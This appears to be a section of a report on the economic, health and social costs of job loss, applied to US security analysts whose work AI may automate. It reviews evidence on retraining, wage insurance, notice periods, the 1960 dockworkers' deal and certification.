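Workers who lose an occupation can lose pay partly because many skills are worth a lot in one occupation and little elsewhere. Gueorgui Kambourov and Iourii Manovskii estimated in 2009 that five years of experience in an occupation raises an American's pay by 12% to 20%. Someone who changes occupation loses much of that advantage, though less if the new work involves similar tasks. Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg found that, for this reason, Germans who change occupation tend to move to one with similar tasks.

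Workers' skills can also lose value even if they don't choose to leave the occupation. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured how technology had changed each occupation using the requirements in nearly all US online job advertisements. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. Employers ask for new skills in new jobs, so displaced workers who lack them have to move to occupations that still use their old skills but pay less.

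The 45% reflects how technology made it harder for people to return to equally good jobs, whatever the reason they had lost their old ones. It is not the share of job losses that technology caused. For example, an analyst might lose their job when their bank merges with a competitor. If most new analyst jobs require experience supervising AI agents, and the bank never used any, the analyst may have to take a job as a system administrator.

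Displaced workers also lose the benefits of seniority. Employers often reward long-serving staff for knowledge that is useless elsewhere, such as which alerts at a university come from students using a harmless service. A new employer has no reason to reward it. In the 1992 working-paper version of their study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found large earnings losses even among people who moved to similar firms. They concluded that these workers had lost something valuable in their relationship with the old employer, but could not identify what it was.

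Some firms pay more than others for the same work, and people who lose a job at such a firm often end up at a worse-paying one. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Jörg Heining found that this explains much of the lasting fall in wages after layoffs in Germany. In the United States it seems to explain less than half of the loss in earnings overall, but about half for people who lost manufacturing jobs. Pay for security work also varies between employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports median pay of $138,650 for security analysts in the information industry, which includes software publishers and telecoms companies, and $125,420 in management and technical consulting. An analyst who moved from the median salary in the first industry to the median in the second would earn about 10% less, though the two industries may employ different kinds of analyst.

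Davis and von Wachter report that displaced workers change jobs more often and have less stable earnings for up to ten years afterward. Those who immediately find a steady job in their old industry do considerably better.

Recessions make these losses larger, partly because, as Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* argues, employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards. An experienced worker who could have returned to a similar job in a good year may have to take a less skilled one, where their unused skills lose value.

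### Health and family

Job loss can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked earnings records of Pennsylvania men from the 1970s and 1980s to deaths anywhere in the United States between 1980 and 2006. In the year after losing a long-held job in a mass layoff, men were 50% to 100% more likely to die than they would otherwise have been. At an age when three in 1,000 men would normally die in a year, that means 4.5 to six deaths per 1,000. The increase shrank quickly but was still 10% to 15% twenty years later. If that smaller increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less.

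Existing ill health is unlikely to explain this result, because a worker's illness doesn't make a whole firm cut its staff. Men who lost more earnings had larger increases in mortality, which suggests that money is part of the explanation. Davis and von Wachter call the Pennsylvania estimate a very bad case because the recession there was deep. Studies in Sweden and Norway, where everyone has public health insurance, also found more deaths in the years after job loss, so losing insurance can't be the only cause.

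Displaced American workers with chronic illnesses see doctors less often and spend less on medicines, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad*. Displaced workers' children are more likely to repeat a school year. Canadians who were between 11 and 14 when their fathers lost a job earned 9% less as young adults than those whose fathers had not.

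Well-paid security staff might suffer less than Pennsylvania's industrial workers, because they usually have more savings and can often do their work despite illness. But many Americans at all pay levels get health insurance through their employers, and a large mortgage can use up savings quickly.

### Identity and standing

In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the textile factory that employed most families had closed. Borrowing from the village library fell by about half, even though people had more free time and the library had stopped charging. Men walked more slowly, stopped often and had trouble saying how they had spent the day. The researchers concluded that work had given people structure and purpose as well as wages.

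Later studies have tried to separate these effects from the loss of income. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their daily lives changed little. People who went straight from work to retirement had no such gain. Retirement probably helped the unemployed because they were no longer failing to meet an expectation to work. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that people who had been unemployed did not fully return to their earlier satisfaction, even after they had new jobs.

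This research is about unemployment, so it offers little evidence about a penetration tester who becomes a system administrator without a gap in employment. The tester keeps a salary and a daily routine but may still lose standing. Vulnerability researchers, for instance, build reputations on the flaws they have found, since software makers often credit them by name when they publish a fix. If AI finds most flaws, this recognition will be harder to earn, even for researchers who keep their jobs.

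People can also suffer from expecting to lose their jobs. Davis and von Wachter found that Americans' worries about layoffs closely follow job market conditions, and argue that the fear itself significantly harms many people. Most security professionals in the CyberEdge survey expected AI to reduce the number of people needed for their work, so this fear may already be harming far more of them than have been dismissed.

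### What a security analyst might lose

The table applies the estimates for each kind of event to a US security analyst earning $129,180, the median pay in May 2025. It assumes the analyst's pay would otherwise have stayed the same, and it discounts the loss from slow decline at 5% a year, as Davis and von Wachter do for layoffs.

| Event | Loss | Cost to the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Mass layoff, unemployment below 6% | 1.4 years' pay | $181,000 |
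| Mass layoff, unemployment 8% or more | 2.8 years' pay | $362,000 |
| Slow decline of the occupation | 2–5% of earnings over 28 years | $40,000–$101,000 |
| Employer automates | 9% of one year's pay | $12,000 |

The last figure averages over all long-serving staff, including those who keep their jobs. The range for slow decline is somewhat high because most of the Swedish losses came late, when discounting reduces them more.

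One way to judge whether the layoff figures are realistic is to convert them into a permanent pay cut. Over 20 years at a 5% discount rate, $181,000 is equivalent to earning 11% less every year, and $362,000 to earning 21% less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives median pay for several occupations an analyst might move to:

| New occupation | Median pay | Difference from security analyst |
|---|---|---|
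| Computer network architect | $134,050 | +4% |
| Database administrator or architect | $126,760 | −2% |
| Computer systems analyst | $105,850 | −18% |
| Network or systems administrator | $99,130 | −23% |
| Computer support specialist | $62,890 | −51% |

An analyst who became a network architect at median pay would lose almost nothing after the job search. One who became a systems administrator and stayed at median pay for 20 years would lose about $393,000, more than the estimated loss for a severe recession. Many analysts come from system administration, so they would find this move easy despite the loss.

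#### Reasons the loss could be smaller

The $181,000 figure is based on a weaker US job market than the current one. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. In years when it was below 5%, the average loss was 1.06 years' pay, which would be $137,000 for this analyst.

Most security layoffs so far have been smaller than those Davis and von Wachter studied, in which a firm shrank by at least 30%. CrowdStrike, for example, cut 5% of its staff in 2025. People who leave firms that are not making mass layoffs lose less in earnings on average, although that group includes people who left by choice. The workers in the study had also spent at least three years with their employer, and someone who changes jobs every two years has less seniority to lose.

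Security skills transfer fairly easily. An analyst who understands networks, operating systems and programming can do much of the work in related occupations, whereas a steelworker's experience was of little use outside a steel mill. Davis and von Wachter's figures average over workers from a wide range of industries, whose chances of reusing their skills are very different.

#### Reasons the loss could be larger

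The median security analyst earns about two and a half times as much as the median American worker, so a job outside computing would usually mean a much larger pay cut than 11%. This is consistent with Kogan and colleagues' finding that highly paid workers lose even from helpful technologies.

Losses also varied with age. Men in their twenties lost 2.1 years' pay on average, but they earned less, so their loss in dollars was about half that of men in their forties and fifties. Men in their thirties lost 1.2 years' pay, or $155,000 at the median analyst's pay. Men aged 51 to 60 lost 1.8 years' pay, or about $233,000, over only ten years. That was 24% of what they would have earned in that time. Older telephone operators who lost their jobs to dialling were also more likely to be out of work ten years later.

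The biggest reason for concern is that AI may also shrink the occupations that analysts would naturally move to, such as programming and system administration. Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended on local conditions and the worker's former industry, so a weak market for computer workers could hurt displaced analysts even if national unemployment stayed at 4%. Their losses may then be closer to the $362,000 estimated for a severe recession.

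The standard method would also miss part of the loss if AI lowered pay throughout the occupation. If a displaced analyst now earns $90,000 while former colleagues still earn $129,000, the estimated loss is $39,000 a year. If AI then cuts the colleagues' pay to $110,000, the estimate falls to $20,000, even though the displaced analyst still earns $90,000.

For the same reason, it may be better to leave a shrinking occupation early. Only about 2% of US security analysts were unemployed in 2025. While unemployment stays around that low, an analyst who loses a job competes with few others for work in neighbouring occupations. An analyst who stays until most employers have automated the job will earn the higher salary for longer, but may then have to look for work alongside thousands of others.

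## What has helped displaced workers, and what is open to security staff?

Economists have tested most of the usual remedies for job loss, though apparently never on security staff. Longer notice before a layoff has the best evidence for people like them. The best-known successes in retraining involved people who earned far less than security staff do.

### Retraining

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) compares programmes such as training, job-search help and subsidised jobs across 207 studies. In the first year after a programme ended, participants were typically 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar non-participants. The gain grew to 3 to 5 points in the second year and 5 to 12 points after that. The benefits of training took time to appear, while job-search help had about the same effect early and late. Subsidised public-sector jobs helped little and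 sometimes did harm.

The programmes were more effective for people who had been unemployed for a long time and less effective for older workers. Few security analysts are currently unemployed for long. A more likely problem for them is having to take a lower-paid job, which a study of employment rates doesn't measure.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, examined how retraining affects pay over a longer period. From 1962 to 2022, the US government's Trade Adjustment Assistance programme supported people who had lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Officials investigated each layoff to decide whether imports were to blame, and some approved more cases than others. Chance largely determined which official handled a case, so Hyman could use records of about 300,000 people to compare similar workers with different odds of approval.

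Workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they studied, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than the others. By then, they no longer earned more per year. This advantage faded only in states where the courses were short, so Hyman thinks the new skills went out of date. Training and extended benefits cost the government about $50,000 per person, and Hyman estimates a yearly return of between 0% and 9.1%.

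An analyst who could work as a systems administrator at the median salary of $99,130 would give up about ten times as much income in a year of full-time study as the workers Hyman studied gave up during their training. Skills learned in 2027 could also go out of date faster than those learned in the 1990s if AI keeps improving at its present rate.

Randomised trials have found larger gains from short courses that prepare people for jobs in one industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports that such courses raised earnings by 12% to 34%, mainly by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations. One provider, Per Scholas in New York, trains people for IT support jobs in 15 weeks at a cost of about $8,000 each. In a trial with 700 applicants, those offered a place earned about $42,000 (16%) more over ten years, according to Arnold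 Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). In the last two of those years, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. MDRC (2020), which ran the trial, found no significant average gain by 2017–18 at any of the project's three other providers, which trained people for other industries.

These results are weak evidence about experienced security staff. Most applicants were unemployed, and those who did not get a place still earned only about $36,000 in the seventh year. Per Scholas turns away people who could easily find a job without its help, which would exclude most laid-off analysts. Its students gained by moving into IT, where analysts already work.

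Per Scholas' *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes new courses beyond IT, in data centres, automation and semiconductor manufacturing, added partly because these careers offer "greater resilience to automation". Per Scholas expects its data centre technicians to earn 2.9 times their previous income of under $17,000, or less than $50,000. That would be a big improvement for its students but a pay cut of more than 60% for the median security analyst.

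### Topping up lower pay

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to people aged 50 or over as an alternative to retraining. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 received half the difference, $5,000 a year, for up to two years.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 workers and compared those just above and just below 50, the minimum age for wage insurance. To account for other rules that change at 50, such as those for disability benefits, they subtracted the difference they found at that age among workers whose applications for trade assistance had failed. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years, workers just too young to qualify earned about $69,000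 in total, and eligible workers earned $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments.

Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. The new jobs paid no less than those of ineligible workers and were no better in other ways. The government gained more from extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits than it spent on the subsidies. The average recipient claimed about $5,600, roughly a ninth of what retraining cost. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, suggests that the subsidies and retraining may have similar long-run effects.

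The scheme would have paid most security analysts nothing, because it covered only new jobs that paid up to $50,000. If a government removed that limit and the $10,000 cap on payments, an analyst who moved from a job paying $129,180 to one paying $99,130 would receive about $15,000 a year. The total would be $30,000, or about 8% of what the move would cost the analyst over 20 years. Analysts might also return to work faster, as workers in the scheme did, since its effects were similar for workers with more and less education.

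### Notice or severance

The Swedish evidence on advance notice is more relevant, because it comes from office workers in private companies. Many Swedish collective agreements give such workers six extra months of notice if they are over 55 and have worked at the firm for ten years. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) compared laid-off workers just above and just below that age. On top of the usual 6.7 months, the older workers received an average of 2.6 extra months rather than the full six, because not all of them qualified and some employers paid them to leave earlier.

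Workers just under 55 took a 9.3% pay cut in their next job, compared with 6.1% for those just over 55. The older group also spent less time out of work. For an analyst on the median salary, that 3.2-percentage-point difference is worth about $4,100 a year.

Longer notice helped because an hour of job search by people still in work was about 12% to 25% more effective than an hour by the unemployed. But workers became about a third less productive once they knew they were leaving. Cederlöf and colleagues estimate that the gains still exceeded the losses by about 30% of a month's pay per worker.

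US federal law requires only two months' notice of a mass layoff from large employers. Security staff may benefit less from notice than other office workers, because employers don't want someone who is about to leave to keep access to their systems. An employer can end that access and keep paying the person until the notice period ends. That would preserve the advantage of looking for work while formally employed, though other employers may guess that the person has been laid off.

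In Sweden, severance pay lengthened the time people spent out of work but did not lead to better jobs. Card, Chetty and Weber (2006), in *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior*, found a similar result among 650,000 Austrians who lost their jobs. Austrian law gave two months' pay to those who had been with their employer for at least three years. During the first 20 weeks, people just over the three-year threshold were 8% to 12% less likely to find a job in any given week than those just under it, and their next jobs were no better.

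Severance can still be useful. People with little money may have to take the first job they can get, and severance lets them wait. A Norwegian study, *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search* (2012), found that severance delayed the return to work less for people with more savings. It would probably also have little effect on how well-paid security staff search for work, so it would simply compensate them for part of their loss.

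### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

Dockworkers on the US West Coast won compensation for giving up their jobs to machines because they could have kept the machines out. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had limited the size of crane loads and set minimum crew sizes. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes eight-man crews in which four men worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. By 1957 the union's leaders expected to lose a long fight over machinery, so they decided to accept it in return for compensation.

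The October 1960 agreement, published as ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), let employers change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they didn't need. It still set a minimum crew for ordinary cargo, including four men in the ship's hold, and barred employers from giving any one man an onerous workload.

In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. The fund paid for early retirement and other benefits. It also guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week if machines reduced the work, but not if trade declined. If the money ran out, the benefits would shrink in proportion. If the union broke the agreement by striking, the employers could hold back up to $13,650 a day.

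Carlsson estimates that the shipping industry saved about $200 million by 1966, so the workers received about a seventh of the savings. Men who retired early received $7,920. Wages, pensions and medical benefits rose too.

The guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered in 1960, so it excluded casual workers and anyone who joined later. Over a third of the members voted against the deal, and younger men were especially critical. Eric Hoffer, a writer and dockworker, said that this generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that an earlier one had won.

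Trade boomed during the Vietnam War, so dockworkers had plenty of work. By 1966 the fund had $13 million left, and the union paid out most of it as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time men. The next contract dropped the guarantee of 35 hours a week and raised the retirement bonus to $13,000. The union gave up the guarantee just before its members were most likely to need it, because the port of Oakland was then buying container cranes, which needed far fewer men. By the mid-1970s shipping companies had largely abandoned San Francisco's docks, and the remaining large ports employed thousands fewer people.

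Security staff have no comparable power. Most don't belong to a union, and employers can buy an AI tool without asking them. Even a deal on the dockworkers' terms would cover only part of what security staff lose. An employer that replaces a median analyst saves about $710,000 in pay over five and a half years, before the cost of the AI. The dockworkers' share, a seventh, would be about $101,000, less than the $181,000 that a mass layoff might cost the analyst.

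### Certificates and licences

Professions without unions usually try to protect themselves by controlling qualifications. Certification shows employers what a person knows, but they can still hire someone without it. Licensing prevents this because only licence holders may legally do the work. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed Americans earned about 18% more than similar people without a licence, while government certification had a much smaller effect on pay.

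Security relies mainly on certification. The best-known certificate is ISC2's CISSP, which requires an exam and normally five years of experience. Some employers require certificates. The US Defense Department, for example, requires approved qualifications for many security roles. Singapore goes further and licenses companies that sell penetration tests or monitoring services.

Laws that require a licence or a security chief do little to stop automation. They make someone answer for the work but don't require people to do it. A licence limits competition from other people, but a licensed company in Singapore can still use AI to watch its clients' networks. Regulators would need a good reason to require human workers, because if an AI system finds more flaws than a certified tester does, using the tester instead makes the client less safe.

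Certificates may help more with changing jobs. An experienced analyst who wants to protect AI systems has few ways to prove competence in such a new field. ISC2, which sells certificates, planned a pilot exam in AI security before the end of 2026 (Dubie, 2026, *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification*).

### Where security staff could go

The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how many analysts leave the occupation each year but not which occupations they join. Most would probably stay close to their old work, as the Germans studied by Gathmann and Schönberg did. The two economists measured the distance between occupations by comparing how much each uses various tasks. If a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the amounts of task i in two occupations, then

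distance = 1 − Σa<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> / √(Σa<sub>i</sub>² × Σb<sub>i</sub>²).

The distance between two occupations is 0 if they use the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Gathmann and Schönberg found that people move to more similar occupations as they gain experience, and that skills tied to particular tasks account for up to 52% of wage growth. Moving to a very different occupation therefore costs an experienced worker more than an inexperienced one.

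The table applies their measure to security, with invented figures for how ten working hours might divide:

| Occupation | Investigating | Building and configuring | Documents and meetings | Distance from analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AI security engineer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Software developer | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Risk officer | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.49 |

If AI takes over investigating and building, the analyst loses eight of every ten hours of work, the AI security engineer and the software developer each lose nine, and the risk officer loses two. Real jobs don't divide so neatly, but occupations close to an analyst's tend to be exposed to the same automation because they involve the same tasks. Moving to a safer job therefore tends to mean a bigger change in the work.

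**Software engineering** pays slightly more than security analysis, but AI is at least as good at programming as it is at security. Firms that bought GitHub's Copilot hired far fewer junior engineers but as many experienced ones as before. An analyst who has never worked as a developer would probably count as a junior. Security staff who already write tools for a living have a better chance of being hired.

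**Risk and audit** work has grown as a share of security job advertisements, mostly because of new regulation. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 29% of respondents to ISC2's 2025 survey said their teams lacked skills in assessing risk, while only 18% said their teams lacked auditing skills. The difference fits what AI can do, since it can do much of an auditor's checking but can't accept a risk on the organisation's behalf. Few people have the authority to accept risks, so moving into risk work suits senior staff better than someone who has spent three years sorting alerts.

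**Securing AI systems** is the closest match, and 41% of respondents said their teams lacked AI skills, more than for any other skill. But SANS found about 2,500 openings in March 2026, or one for every 77 US security analysts. Much of the work is attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, which other AI systems can help with. Still, demand should grow as companies give agents more access, and people who move early can gain experience that few others have yet.

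What security staff need to study depends on the kind of AI work they want to do. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has approved outlines for two college programmes. The programme on using AI for security builds on networking and network defence, which an analyst already knows. The programme on protecting AI systems adds advanced mathematics and deep learning. By July 2026, ten colleges and universities met the requirements for the first programme and three met those for the second, with one meeting both. The easier programme therefore prepares more people for work that AI is taking over.

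### What professional bodies and governments have proposed

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 would prepare people for new security jobs. The NSA launched its AI programmes in 2025, and the US National Science Foundation refocused its security scholarships on AI in 2026. Scholarship holders must work for the government after graduating, which became harder when federal agencies froze hiring in 2025.

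ISC2 launched a coalition of employers, practitioners and standards bodies in October 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* that it will produce guides, not new standards. The guides will help employers describe jobs combining AI and security, and help candidates prepare for them. ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, hopes the first guide will be ready by spring 2027. Clearer advertisements could help analysts whose experience fits a job but whose titles don't, though they won't create jobs. Beale accepts that nobody yet knows how AI will affect demand for security staff.

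Governments have offered less to people who lose their jobs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended using existing Labor Department money to quickly retrain workers displaced by AI. Hyman's results suggest that the benefits of such short courses fade.

Other measures are meant to record job losses. Since March 2025, New York's form for mass layoff notices has asked employers whether automation contributed. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. Employers might blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention AI when it was the cause. But regular reports would at least count the people laid off, which surveys of security managers have not done.
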